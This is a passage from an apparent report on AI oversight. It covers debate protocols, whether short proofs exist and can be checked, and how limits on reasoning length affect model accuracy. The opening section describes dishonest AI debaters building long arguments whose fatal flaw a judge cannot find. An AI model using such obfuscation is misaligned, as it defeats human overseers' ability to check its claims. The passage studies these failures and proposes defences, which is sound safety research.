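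In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They use a similar example with a much larger number, but they don't think such cases would be a real difficulty, because the judge could learn that factoring is hard and distrust arguments of this sort. They were more worried by debates that people held in 2020 on physics questions, such as problems about icebergs and a ball on a string. Dishonest debaters could often build a long argument with a fatal error that nobody could find. The debaters repeatedly chose a plausible claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and had about an even chance of being true otherwise.

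The judge can't reject every long argument whose opponent says "there is a mistake somewhere", because a dishonest opponent can say the same about an honest argument. In two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out, less than half of the argument already contained about 30 claims, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of individual claims for the honest side to win.

They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if checking parts of it at random would reveal a flaw if there were one. The argument must be either short enough to search or robust enough to fail only when it contains many mistakes. If the debaters have realistic computing power, the class of questions that debate can settle shrinks from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly NP with a randomized checker. So in the worst case, debate may settle little more than a judge could by reading one argument.

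### Arguments that can survive mistakes

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) respond to this problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice still divides her claim into parts, but Bob now estimates how likely each part is to be true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a part and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that part, and so on, until a person judges the last one. Alice earns a reward only if she is right about the direction of Bob's error.

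Suppose one of ten parts is false and neither side knows which. Bob can rate each as 90% likely. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw the same way in the next round, his error falls to about one point, so Alice gains very little from an argument whose flaw she can't find.

A dishonest Bob could use the same tactic against a true claim. If he rates ten true and independent parts at 90% each, the chance that all ten are true seems to be only 35%. The protocol's guarantee that an honest Alice can win therefore holds only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts can't greatly change the probability of the whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to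 remove the majority. They express this as a stability of *ρ* = 4, where a lower number means a more stable argument.

If Alice has no stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim even if it is true, so the protocol is safe but incomplete. An honest Bob can win on average without much more computing than Alice, but how much more depends on the number of parts in each claim. With *q* parts, the bound on his effort includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), which is over a billion for ten parts. The theorem also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The procedure in the proof can't be run because each step requires the true answers, so developers would have to hope that training produces one. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which three researchers found and corrected.

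Li and colleagues simplified the protocol in October 2026. Bob can win at once by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to mistakes. Otherwise he picks one part of her argument at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each part matters. If her original claim is false, he catches her with probability at least 1/*ρ*^*d* in a debate of *d* rounds. This bound holds for every question, not only on average. Suppose that each claim rests on 99 papers, of which 66 support it, and that the debate lasts three rounds. The full argument has 970,299 claims at its lowest level, but Bob would catch a false original claim with probability at least 1/64 in each debate, and with 99% probability over about 300 debates.

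They also prove that nobody can do much better by only asking for human judgements without knowing how people reach them, because about *ρ*^*d* judgements are necessary. If only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, one mistake among them overturns the majority, so Bob may have to check all 50.

A mathematical proof is as sensitive as an argument can be, because a single wrong step invalidates it. This means *ρ* equals the number of parts and *ρ*^*d* is the number of steps in the whole proof, so random checking saves no work. But a kernel can check every step of a formal proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply Lean proofs for mathematical claims and use prover-estimator debate for claims that depend on judgement.

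For those other claims, a strict length limit could do harm. A prover who has to be brief will leave out evidence that isn't strictly necessary, so every remaining part of the argument has to be right. Asking for more independent evidence makes the argument longer but lets the judge rely on a small sample of it.

### Worst cases and ordinary ones

These theorems all concern the hardest questions of a given kind, which may be nothing like the questions people ask. Three-table seating is hard in general, but a guest list may include four people who have all quarrelled with one another. The six quarrels among them prove that no plan exists, and the host can check them in a minute. Similarly, Gödel's theorem gives no reason to think that a useful engineering result needs a proof with a googolplex of symbols.

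There is also no theorem that useful results have short arguments. Mathematicians' experience may be misleading here, because the theorems they know best are the ones people managed to prove and explain.

In practice, an overseer who sets a limit and receives no argument can't tell whether the claim is false, whether it is true but has no short argument, or whether a short argument exists that the system failed to find. Checking every text within the limit would settle whether a short formal proof exists, but even a one-page limit allows far too many texts to check.

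## How much of the length of actual proofs is needed

No program can calculate how short a proof could be, but people can check whether anyone has shortened real proofs. If somebody cuts a proof from 1,000 lines to 100, this shows that most of the original lines were unnecessary, but not that all of the remaining 100 are needed. A short proof can also be hard to read, as a famous computer proof from 1996 was.

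### The Robbins problem

In 1933 the American mathematician Edward Huntington gave three equations from which all the laws of Boolean algebra follow. Boolean algebra is the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". If *x* + *y* means "*x* or *y*" and n(*x*) means "not *x*", the equations are:

*x* + *y* = *y* + *x*

(*x* + *y*) + *z* = *x* + (*y* + *z*)

n(n(*x*) + *y*) + n(n(*x*) + n(*y*)) = *x*

Shortly afterwards his student Herbert Robbins suggested replacing the third equation with one that has one fewer "not":

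n(n(*x* + *y*) + n(*x* + n(*y*))) = *x*

In words, "(*x* or *y*) and (*x* or not *y*)" equals *x*, which is true in Boolean algebra. Neither Huntington nor Robbins could settle whether Huntington's third equation follows from Robbins's equation and the other two. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Robbins equation*, the logician Alfred Tarski gave the problem to many of his students and colleagues, and it stayed open until 1996.

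In the early 1980s S. Winker proved by hand that a Robbins algebra is Boolean if it contains some *C* and *D* for which n(*C* + *D*) = n(*C*). McCune (1996), in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*, reports that EQP, a program he wrote at Argonne National Laboratory, proved that every Robbins algebra contains such a *C* and *D*.

EQP substituted equations into one another, which can produce far more equations than a computer can store, so McCune limited the complexity of the search. In the successful search, EQP threw away any equation with more than 70 symbols and considered only the simplest ways of matching two expressions. *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture* (Hurd, 2004) gives an example in which the limit on matching reduced the number of matches from 1,044,569 to 139. Such limits can block every route to a proof, so McCune tried different combinations of settings.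 After 14 searches and about five weeks of computer time, EQP found a proof on 10 October 1996. The last search took about eight days.

The proof has only about 15 steps, but they are hard to follow because the expressions are deeply nested. An early step might substitute Robbins's equation into itself. If *x* becomes n(n(*x*) + *y*) and *y* becomes *x* + *y*, the equation simplifies to:

n(n(n(n(*x*) + *y*) + *x* + *y*) + *y*) = n(n(*x*) + *y*)

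This already has four nested "not"s. It has 19 symbols, not counting brackets, and EQP allowed 70. A reader can check the substitution but can't tell why anyone would choose it.

McCune used EQP's proof to guide another program, Otter, to a more detailed proof of the same theorem. A very simple program checked every step, and people also checked the proof by hand. But according to Encyclopedia of Mathematics, mathematicians and logicians who studied it carefully gained little insight into the problem, and every proof known by 2000 built on EQP's.

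Kauffman (2001), in *The Robbins problem*, argued that people could understand EQP's proof after a change of notation. If so, part of the difficulty came from the notation, and the proof could be made readable without changing its length or logic. EQP's version would have met a limit of a page or two. A limit on nesting might have excluded it, or led somebody to look for better notation sooner.

### Why counterexamples can be quick to check

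Two AI results of 2026 are short for a different reason. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about polynomial formulas that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. For example, one pair of formulas turns (*x*, *y*) into (*x* + *y*², *y*), and another pair undoes this by turning (*u*, *v*) into (*u* − *v*², *v*). The Jacobian determinant measures how much the formulas stretch or shrink space near each point, and in this example it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that whenever the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some polynomial formulas undo the original ones.

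By July 2026 a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. To check a counterexample of this kind, a reader can work out the determinant and then find two different inputs that give the same output. No formula can undo such a map, because it would have to turn one output back into two inputs.

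A conjecture that every object of some kind has a property may cover infinitely many objects, but one exception disproves it. How easy the exception is to check depends on the property. A reader can check any exception to the Jacobian conjecture with ordinary algebra. An exception is harder to check in the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some closed subspace, other than the whole space and the subspace containing only zero, into itself. For example, a rotation of ordinary space maps its axis into itself.

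On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted Claude's five-page paper proving that the answer is no, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported. The paper had to describe an operator and also prove that none of infinitely many subspaces works, so its reader has to follow an argument as well as a calculation.

A counterexample to the Robbins conjecture would have had to be infinite, because every finite system that obeys Robbins's equation also obeys Huntington's. Nobody could have checked it by going through a table of values.

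A true conjecture has no counterexample, so a system that had to keep its answers this short would be better at refuting conjectures than at proving them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was initially 17 million lines long.

### What definitions and lemmas save in human mathematics

A major result can fit in five pages because readers already know many definitions and theorems. Aksenov and colleagues measured how much referring to earlier definitions and theorems shortens the entries in Mathlib. For each entry, they counted the tokens in its written form and the basic terms it would contain if every reference were replaced with what it stands for. They also counted the layers of definitions and lemmas beneath it.

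Entries were typically written in roughly 50 to 120 tokens, whether they had a few layers underneath them or 300. Their expanded length roughly doubled with each layer. One entry with seven tokens expands to about 10^48 terms.

Aksenov and colleagues compare this to decimal notation, which needs only seven digits for a million instead of a million strokes. Decimal notation works because the strokes are all alike and their order doesn't matter. Aksenov and colleagues prove that if order matters and the number of abbreviations grows only polynomially with their length, some texts can't be shortened by more than a constant factor. Since Mathlib behaves more like decimal notation, they conclude that the mathematics people value is a small and unusually compressible part of everything that could be proved.

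This is a reason to be optimistic about short proofs, but only for readers who know the earlier layers. It also describes mathematics that people chose to write and others edited, and AI-written proofs may have a different structure.

### AI-written proofs repeat themselves more

Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compared intermediate claims in Mathlib with those in 96 randomly chosen projects from OpenAI's library, which contained about 36,000 theorems. Intermediate claims are the small lemmas that an author proves inside a longer proof.

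Suppose a proof needs the same 20-step argument in three places. Writing it out each time takes 60 steps. Proving it once as an intermediate claim takes 24 steps: 20 for the argument and, by Aryal's count, four for naming the claim and using it three times. A claim that the proof uses only once saves nothing and adds two steps.

Aryal removed the intermediate claims from each proof by writing out their arguments wherever the proof used them, then had a program look for repeated passages worth naming. This estimates how much length a perfectly organised author could save. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the available saving, measured on a logarithmic scale, compared with 73% for Mathlib and 61% for human research projects, which are less polished than Mathlib.

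Part of this gap comes from automated tactics, which are commands that make Lean work out a passage by itself. These passages are often repetitive, and an author can't name anything inside them. Among proofs that use no automated tactics, the figures were 55% for OpenAI, 86% for Mathlib and 82% for the human research projects.

The percentages exaggerate the difference, because most proofs had little repetition to remove. Aryal's averages imply that naming every repeated passage worth naming would shorten OpenAI's written-out proofs by about 8% and Mathlib's by about 3%. In both libraries, the authors' useful claims saved about 2%. OpenAI's proofs scored lower mainly because they had more repetition to remove. Some individual proofs, including human ones, could shrink much more. A Mathlib proof about a matrix called *E*₈ could go from 561,653 steps to 21,052.

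OpenAI's proofs also contained more claims that didn't save space. Intermediate claims made 40% of OpenAI's proofs longer, compared with 13% of the proofs in Mathlib.

Aryal's controls changed several first impressions. OpenAI's proofs are longer than Mathlib's mostly because they call more automation. They also seemed to have more scope for compression among the claims their authors had named, but this difference disappeared in proofs without automation. In the first 67 projects, OpenAI seemed to save more than Mathlib by reusing lemmas across a project, but the difference was no longer statistically significant with 94 projects. OpenAI's proofs leave more assumptions unused than Mathlib's, but human research projects leave just as many.

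Aryal's method counts only identical repetitions. Mathematicians often shorten proofs more by proving a general lemma and applying it to different cases, and the method can't detect where a proof could have used such a lemma but didn't.

Asher and Pellegrino (2026), in *Lean Census*, looked at reuse across whole libraries. They compared Mathlib and two other human-written libraries with four AI-generated ones. (They counted a library as human-written if people reviewed every contribution, even if AI had drafted some of it.)

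| | Human-written libraries | AI-generated libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate claims per theorem | 0.21 to 0.64 | 0.81 to 3.22 |
| Median proof length | 10 to 17 tokens | 22 to 49 tokens |
| Share of text in entries used exactly once | 31% to 43% | 37% to 61% |
| Share of entries that other files can't use | 1% to 4% | 14% to 37% |

Other proofs can't use an intermediate claim made inside a proof, so an author who needs it elsewhere has to prove it again. But some of the difference in the number of intermediate claims may come from what the proofs are for. Mathlib's archive of one-off proofs, which people write and review, has 0.89 intermediate claims per theorem, like the AI-generated libraries. The archive also makes most of its entries available to other files, as the rest of Mathlib does, so purpose doesn't explain why the AI-generated libraries differ from Mathlib in that respect.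 Asher and Pellegrino haven't tested whether their statistics improve when people reorganise a library, and they leave open whether the statistics track what reviewers mean by quality.

### Programs that shorten proofs afterwards

A more direct way to measure unnecessary length is to try removing it. Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) did this in *ProofOptimizer* with proofs by AI models trained only to produce correct ones. One such proof, of a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, had 4,357 lines and was 16 times as long as the same argument in ordinary mathematical writing.

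ProofOptimizer first deletes commands that do nothing. A language model with 7 billion parameters then suggests shorter versions of the proof, Lean checks them, and the program keeps the shortest correct one and repeats the process on it. To train the model, Gu and colleagues collected 145,000 proofs, had the model propose four simplifications of each, and trained it on the correct ones that were at least 20% shorter. After three rounds, the model could shorten proofs without having seen human examples. They also trained a version with a reward proportional to how much it shortened each proof. That version did better on a single attempt, but its attempts were less varied, so it gained less from extra attempts.

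The full method shortened proofs by an average of 87% on miniF2F, a set of mostly school-level competition problems, and by 57% on PutnamBench, which has problems from a university competition. It shortened four Olympiad proofs by 49%. Longer proofs were harder to shorten, so the total length of the PutnamBench proofs fell by only 45%.

Entrants in the Lean Refactor Arena, a competition held in late 2026, tried to improve working proofs of 60 theorems. A proof's score depends equally on how much shorter it is than the original, how much less work Lean has to do to process it, and whether it still works in other versions of Lean. *Par for the Proof* (Rao, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that used OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to propose new proofs and cost an average of $2.83 per theorem. Its proofs were about 80% shorter on average.

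| Proofs | Average length before | Average length after | Fall in total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, miniF2F | 334 tokens | 75 tokens | 78% |
| Gu and colleagues, PutnamBench | 1,468 tokens | 811 tokens | 45% |
| Rao and colleagues, PutnamBench | 2,732 tokens | 87 tokens | 97% |
| Rao and colleagues, other sources | 1,163 tokens | 210 tokens | 82% |

The two PutnamBench samples contain different proofs, so the comparison isn't exact. But the ten proofs in the Arena were longer and still shrank far more, which suggests that the small model Gu and colleagues used limited the shortening more than the proofs themselves did.

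Most of the reduction came from finding a different argument. When Rao and colleagues ran a program that could only make local edits, such as deleting a step or merging two identical cases, it scored far below the language model. Even the language model usually settled on a proof's structure within its first eight turns and then refined it. Rao and colleagues think that further gains would need "proofs built differently from the start". Some proofs shrank much less, such as one that went from 2,879 tokens to 1,448, and one with only four tokens did not shrink at all.

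### Whether fewer tokens make a proof easier to read

One of the largest reductions in Rao and colleagues' entry was for a problem from the 1964 Putnam competition. It concerns a family of subsets of a finite set. Any two members of the family share an element, and every subset outside the family shares none with at least one member. The problem is to prove that the family contains exactly half of all the subsets. The original Lean proof had 1,754 tokens, and the new one has 27. It cites a Mathlib theorem about such families, does some arithmetic, and uses an automated tactic for the rest.

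The new proof is much clearer to a reader who knows the theorem, but other readers have to look it up, and the theorem's proof is not included in the 27 tokens. A longer argument that doesn't require the library pairs each subset with its complement, the set of everything the subset leaves out. The family can't contain both, because they have nothing in common. If it contained neither, some member would have nothing in common with the subset, and so would lie inside the complement. Another member would lie inside the subset for the same reason. Those two members would have nothing in common, which is impossible. So the family contains exactly one subset from each pair.

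Counting tokens rewards some things that don't help readers. A lemma's name counts as one token however long it is, as *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (2026) explains, so citing a lemma adds little to the count even if the reader has never heard of it. A call to an automated tactic also uses few tokens, although it may replace a page of reasoning. The Arena also measures Lean's work, which discourages computationally heavy automation but doesn't save the reader time. Removing tokens can also increase Lean's work. When Rao and colleagues' entry cut one physics proof from 12 tokens to six, Lean had to do 20% more work. In *Compile-Gated Lean Proof Refactoring with Enterprise Agent Practices* (2026), the amount of extra work that would cancel out the benefit of removing one token varied more than ten-thousandfold between problems.

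A program that minimises tokens may also remove intermediate claims that the proof uses only once, since they don't shorten it. Aryal found that 74% of the intermediate claims in Mathlib are of this kind. Mathlib's reviewers accept them, and they show the reader what the argument has established so far. So a count of steps can't show whether the extra claims in OpenAI's proofs are clutter or help the reader.

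Gu and colleagues say that long proofs are hard for people to understand, but their experiments measured length, speed and the value of the shorter proofs as training data. Rao and colleagues measured what the competition scored. Finding out whether the shorter proofs are easier to read would require giving both versions to mathematicians and comparing how long they took to read them and what they could explain afterwards.

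### Setting the limit after the proof exists

All of these programs start from a complete proof, so a length limit does much less harm. If Lean rejects a shorter version, the longer one is still there, and an overseer already knows that the theorem is true. A limit on the first version would risk losing the result altogether. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shrank from 17 million lines to 76,000 within five days, but only after the long version had been found.

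An overseer could therefore accept a long proof once a kernel has checked it, and ask for a shorter version only when people need to read it. At about three dollars a theorem, shortening a proof would often cost less than an hour of a mathematician's time. It won't always work, though. Mathematicians have had a correct proof of the four colour theorem for 50 years and still have no short one.

McCune limited EQP's search to spare the computer from examining millions of complicated equations, rather than to make the proof readable. The limits didn't produce a readable proof, since an equation of 70 symbols is still long for a person to read. He also needed several attempts to choose the limits, because one that was too strict could have kept EQP from finding the proof.

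Shortening a finished proof is safe in Lean because the kernel checks each new version. There is no such check for an argument in ordinary language. A model that shortens a correct argument may leave out a step that the conclusion needs, so the overseer would have to check the short version as carefully as if it were new.

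## What accuracy models lose when their reasoning is kept short

Limiting a model's reasoning before it has found an answer can make it less accurate, because it may need the missing steps to find the answer. How much accuracy it loses depends on the problem, the model and how the developer imposes the limit. By contrast, a program can safely shorten a proof that Lean has already accepted.

### Why written steps add capability

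Nearly all language models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. In each layer, every position in the text can use only results from the layer below. A model with 50 layers therefore does about 50 rounds of computation in sequence. A longer text allows more computation in parallel but doesn't add rounds. To get more rounds, the model has to write a token and then read it back as part of the text.

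He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ceiling of a Task*, using a problem with a known answer. A regular icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces, has 60 rotations that leave it looking the same. Doing several in a row has the same effect as doing one of the 60, and the task is to say which one. Small transformers that wrote down the running result after each rotation solved lists of up to 128 rotations perfectly. When the researchers replaced the running results with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing.

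Models that wrote nothing could follow only the start of a list of rotations. Two-layer models kept track of about 8, four-layer models about 30, and eight-layer models about 110. Models that wrote down only some of the running results did no better than guessing. That may be a failure of training, since a four-layer model can evidently combine a few rotations without writing anything down.

Theory supports the experiment. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proved that a transformer's abilities grow with the number of steps it may write. If that number can be any polynomial in the length of the question, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Without written steps, they can solve only problems that can be solved in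 a fixed number of rounds of computation.

Other researchers have asked how many steps particular problems need, such as parity, which is whether a string of zeros and ones has an odd number of ones. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) describes a one-layer transformer that needs at most *k* − 1 written steps for *k* digits. For 1, 0, 1, 1, it could write that the first pair is odd, the second pair is even, and the whole string is therefore odd.

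Transformers can in principle compute parity in one pass, because a few layers can count, but in practice they seem to need written steps, as Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*. They proved the minimum number of steps that a simplified kind of transformer needs for several problems. Known methods come within a logarithmic factor of those minimums, so better training could not shorten the reasoning on these problems by much.

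These theorems describe what happens as questions get longer, so an overseer can't use them to work out how many tokens a particular business plan needs. They also don't require the written steps to make sense to a person.

### What models can do without writing anything

In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) asked models to answer mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems that take a person 3.5 minutes. This time horizon had been doubling every nine months, and would reach about nine minutes by the end of 2026 if the trend continued. Repeating the problem in the prompt improved the results substantially, perhaps because the extra text gave the model more room for parallel computation.

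He and colleagues measured the same thing in open models by letting them finish reasoning, then replacing the reasoning with filler and making them answer at once. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, four models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters lost 52 to 60 percentage points, which left their accuracy at 13% to 33%. The largest model lost 82 points on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which is much harder. Larger models solved more problems without reasoning, but the share that depended on reasoning did not shrink.

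Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. The sentence that stated the answer was still there, so the models only had to find and copy it. The models therefore needed their reasoning to reach an answer, but the order of the sentences mattered little once the answer was written down.

### Prompts, cut-offs and effort settings

The simplest way to limit reasoning is to ask the model to write less. *Chain of Draft* (2025) asks a model to write each step as tersely as possible. For a question about a shop that had 42 loaves and sold 15, the model might write "42 − 15 = 27" instead of two sentences. In tests on arithmetic, common-sense and symbolic problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used far fewer tokens than with ordinary reasoning and was about as accurate or more accurate.

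Developers can also train a model to adjust its thoroughness to a setting. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that the model receives the user's chosen effort level along with the prompt and has learned in training how thorough to be at each level. In Anthropic's example, the model produces roughly seven times as many tokens at high effort as at the lower setting. Neither prompts nor effort levels guarantee a maximum length.

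A hard cut-off guarantees a maximum length, but it can greatly reduce accuracy. In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with a limit of 512 tokens for reasoning and answer together. The model got 56.9% right in its reasoning mode. In its ordinary mode, where it simply writes out a solution, it got 93.1% right and used an average of 152 tokens.

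The reasoning itself was not at fault. The model finished within the limit on 37.4% of the problems and got 99.0% of those right. On the rest, the limit cut it off, and a program that looked for an answer in the unfinished text found the right one 31.8% of the time. Together these give the overall figure:

0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%

A larger version with 27 billion parameters did worse, at 18.4%, because it reasoned for longer and almost never finished. On GSM8K, the reasoning mode caught up with the ordinary mode only at 2,048 tokens, and on MATH-500 it was still behind at that limit.

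### A reward that includes length

A model can do much better if training prepares it for the limit. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added a request such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to each training problem and used the reward

*r* = *c* − 0.0003 × |*T* − *n*|

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *T* is the requested length and *n* is the actual length. Suppose the request is for 1,000 tokens. A correct answer of 1,200 tokens earns 1 − 0.0003 × 200 = 0.94. A correct answer of 3,000 tokens earns 1 − 0.0003 × 2,000 = 0.40. Both earn more than a wrong answer of exactly the right length, which earns 0.

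This reward also penalises answers that are too short. Aggarwal and Welleck therefore trained a second version to treat *T* as a maximum, with the reward

*r* = *c* × (0.0003 × (*T* − *n*) + 0.5)

and they replaced any value of the bracket below 0 with 0 and any value above 1 with 1. (They give the figure 0.0003 for the first reward, and the table uses it for both.)

| Answer, with *T* = 1,000 | Reward for an exact length | Reward for a maximum length |
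|---|---|---|
| Correct, 400 tokens | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Correct, 1,200 tokens | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 0.40 | 0 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 0 | 0 |

A model that has solved the problem in 400 tokens gains by padding its answer under the first reward and by stopping under the second.

Aggarwal and Welleck trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 mathematics problems and tested it with requests for 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens. On mathematics, the average length of its output was within about 3% of the request. At the two shortest lengths, it scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than the same model did when it was cut off and forced to answer. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the length, so each doubling added about the same amount, and longer answers gained less accuracy per additional token.

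The version with a maximum length was as accurate as a model trained with the same 4,000-token limit but no reward for brevity. Words that signal self-correction and checking were about half as common in its 512-token outputs as in its 4,096-token ones, so it checked its own work less when its reasoning was kept short.

### How many tokens each problem needs

*How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) proposes that, for a given model, every problem has a token complexity, the smallest number of tokens the model needs to solve it. If this is right, a model fails below that number and succeeds above it, and how the prompt asks for brevity matters little.

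Suppose three problems take 20, 50 and 200 tokens to solve. With a limit of 200 tokens per problem, a model can solve all three and may use up to 600 tokens. The minimum it needs is 270, an average of 90 per problem, but with a uniform limit of 90 it would solve only the two easier ones. To save tokens without losing accuracy, a model has to use more on harder problems and fewer on easier ones, and a problem's difficulty may not be clear before the model tries it.

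Current methods are far from this ideal. On the mathematics questions in the MMLU-Pro benchmark, asking models to be concise reduced their tokens by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4, while the theoretical limit for the same accuracy was a factor of 3.2 to 11.2. Token complexity also depends on the model. In one comparison, it averaged 42.4 tokens for Claude Haiku and 17.9 for Claude Sonnet, although their accuracy was similar.

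Unnecessary tokens are easy to find in practice. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, give the example of simplifying this expression:

√(2.5² − 0.7²) / (2.7 − 2.5)

The numerator is √5.76 = 2.4 and the denominator is 0.2, so the answer is 12. A Qwen model with 8 billion parameters used 3,243 tokens because it did the whole calculation in decimals and then again in fractions. After it was trained to be brief, it used 685 tokens and got the same answer.

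### Easy problems lose little, hard ones a lot

Zeng and colleagues report that brevity training made this model more accurate as well as briefer. Its average score on four sets of mathematics problems rose from 61.9% to 68.3%, while its average length fell by 63%. But the original model had a limit of 8,192 tokens in this test and must often have run out, since it averaged 7,737 on AIME problems. Another experiment in the same paper gave the original models more room. Comparing those results with the brief models' scores gives a different picture:

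| Problem set | 4B model, long | 4B model, brief | 8B model, long | 8B model, brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.8% | 90.2% | 94.4% | 94.2% |
| AMC | 84.3% | 71.1% | 80.7% | 81.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 68.4% | 58.1% | 68.3% | 63.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 60.0% | 30.0% | 46.7% | 33.3% |

The long versions averaged about 9,000 tokens per problem and the brief ones a little over 2,000, a cut of about three-quarters. With the brief versions, the 8-billion-parameter model lost almost no accuracy on the two easier sets but lost 13 points on AIME, the hardest set. AIME has only 30 problems, so that is a difference of four problems. The smaller model lost accuracy on every set, including half of its correct answers on AIME.

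*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) found a similar divide. On GSM8K and MATH-500, accuracy was essentially the same with 256 tokens of thinking, the smallest limit tested, as with no limit. On AIME, accuracy did not settle at any limit. The MATH-500 result seems to conflict with the large losses that He and colleagues measured when they removed the reasoning, possibly because they forced an immediate answer, whereas a model that can still write out a solution after its thinking ends can continue reasoning in that solution.

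Stronger models also need room for hard problems. Zeng and colleagues let six of them reason with practically no limit, then counted any answer as wrong if it had gone over a given length. The table shows three of the six:

| Limit in tokens | Gemini-3-Flash | Qwen3-Next-80B | Qwen-3.6-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No practical limit | 91.4% | 89.4% | 92.2% |
| 32,000 | 91.4% | 88.0% | 80.0% |
| 16,000 | 90.4% | 77.3% | 55.9% |
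| 8,000 | 73.8% | 60.2% | 38.5% |
| 2,000 | 31.1% | 27.7% | 7.8% |
| Average length without a limit | 4,844 | 8,619 | 18,099 |

The model that was most accurate without a token limit was the least accurate with one, because it wrote the most. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, Gemini-3-Flash still solved 51.8% of MATH-500 but none of the AIME problems. These figures exaggerate how much accuracy a limit must take away, since the models weren't told about it and couldn't adapt.

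### Whether long reasoning makes answers worse

Longer reasoning can lead a model away from a correct answer, so a limit could improve accuracy. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy, but the tasks had to be designed for that purpose. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, models stayed accurate when they reasoned for longer.

Many graphs show accuracy falling as reasoning gets longer, but Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, explain that this can happen without any answer getting worse. Suppose a model has the right answer to three of four problems, then finishes two of those three. It has the right answer to one of the two problems left, so accuracy among unfinished problems has fallen from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed. In tests of six reasoning models, easy problems finished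 early, and this caused every fall in accuracy among the unfinished ones. The answers to problems that were still running generally stayed the same or improved.

Zhou and colleagues measured the harm from continued reasoning directly, by taking 379 points where a small model already had the right answer and letting it continue four times from each. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points. In 348 cases the model kept the right answer all four times, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses.

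An ideal stopping rule that knew the correct answer and stopped each attempt at the best moment would have raised the small model's accuracy from 77.3% to 79.1% and cut its tokens by 39%. None of the 44 practical rules tested on this model improved accuracy while saving tokens. An overseer can therefore hope to save many tokens by stopping a model early, but should not expect more accurate answers.

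### Current models at different effort levels

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has five effort levels. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gives each a score on its Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, science, knowledge and office work. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists these results:

| Effort level | Index score | Output tokens for the whole index |
|---|---|---|
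| Maximum | 57 | 54.3 million |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 million |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million |
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million |

Reducing effort from maximum to high removes more than half of the tokens and lowers accuracy by two points, while reducing it from medium to low removes another 43% and lowers accuracy by nine points. The pattern was similar in the older experiments on mathematics, where the first cuts also lowered accuracy less than the last ones.

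Newer models can also do more with the same amount of text. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and OpenAI's models gave most of the best available combinations of score and output length. Models from different companies can also use very different amounts of text to reach the same score. In September, on an earlier version of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 used 78,000 for the same score. A length limit that suits one model could therefore greatly reduce the accuracy of another that is equally capable.

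The loss in accuracy varies widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. Digital Applied (2026) reports from Anthropic's system card that Claude Fable 5's family of models scored about 11.5% at low effort and 30.9% at maximum effort on a set of very hard programming tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 5% to 6% at every effort level. A limit on reasoning reduces accuracy most on tasks that a model can solve only with long reasoning, and has little effect on tasks the model can't solve even without the limit.

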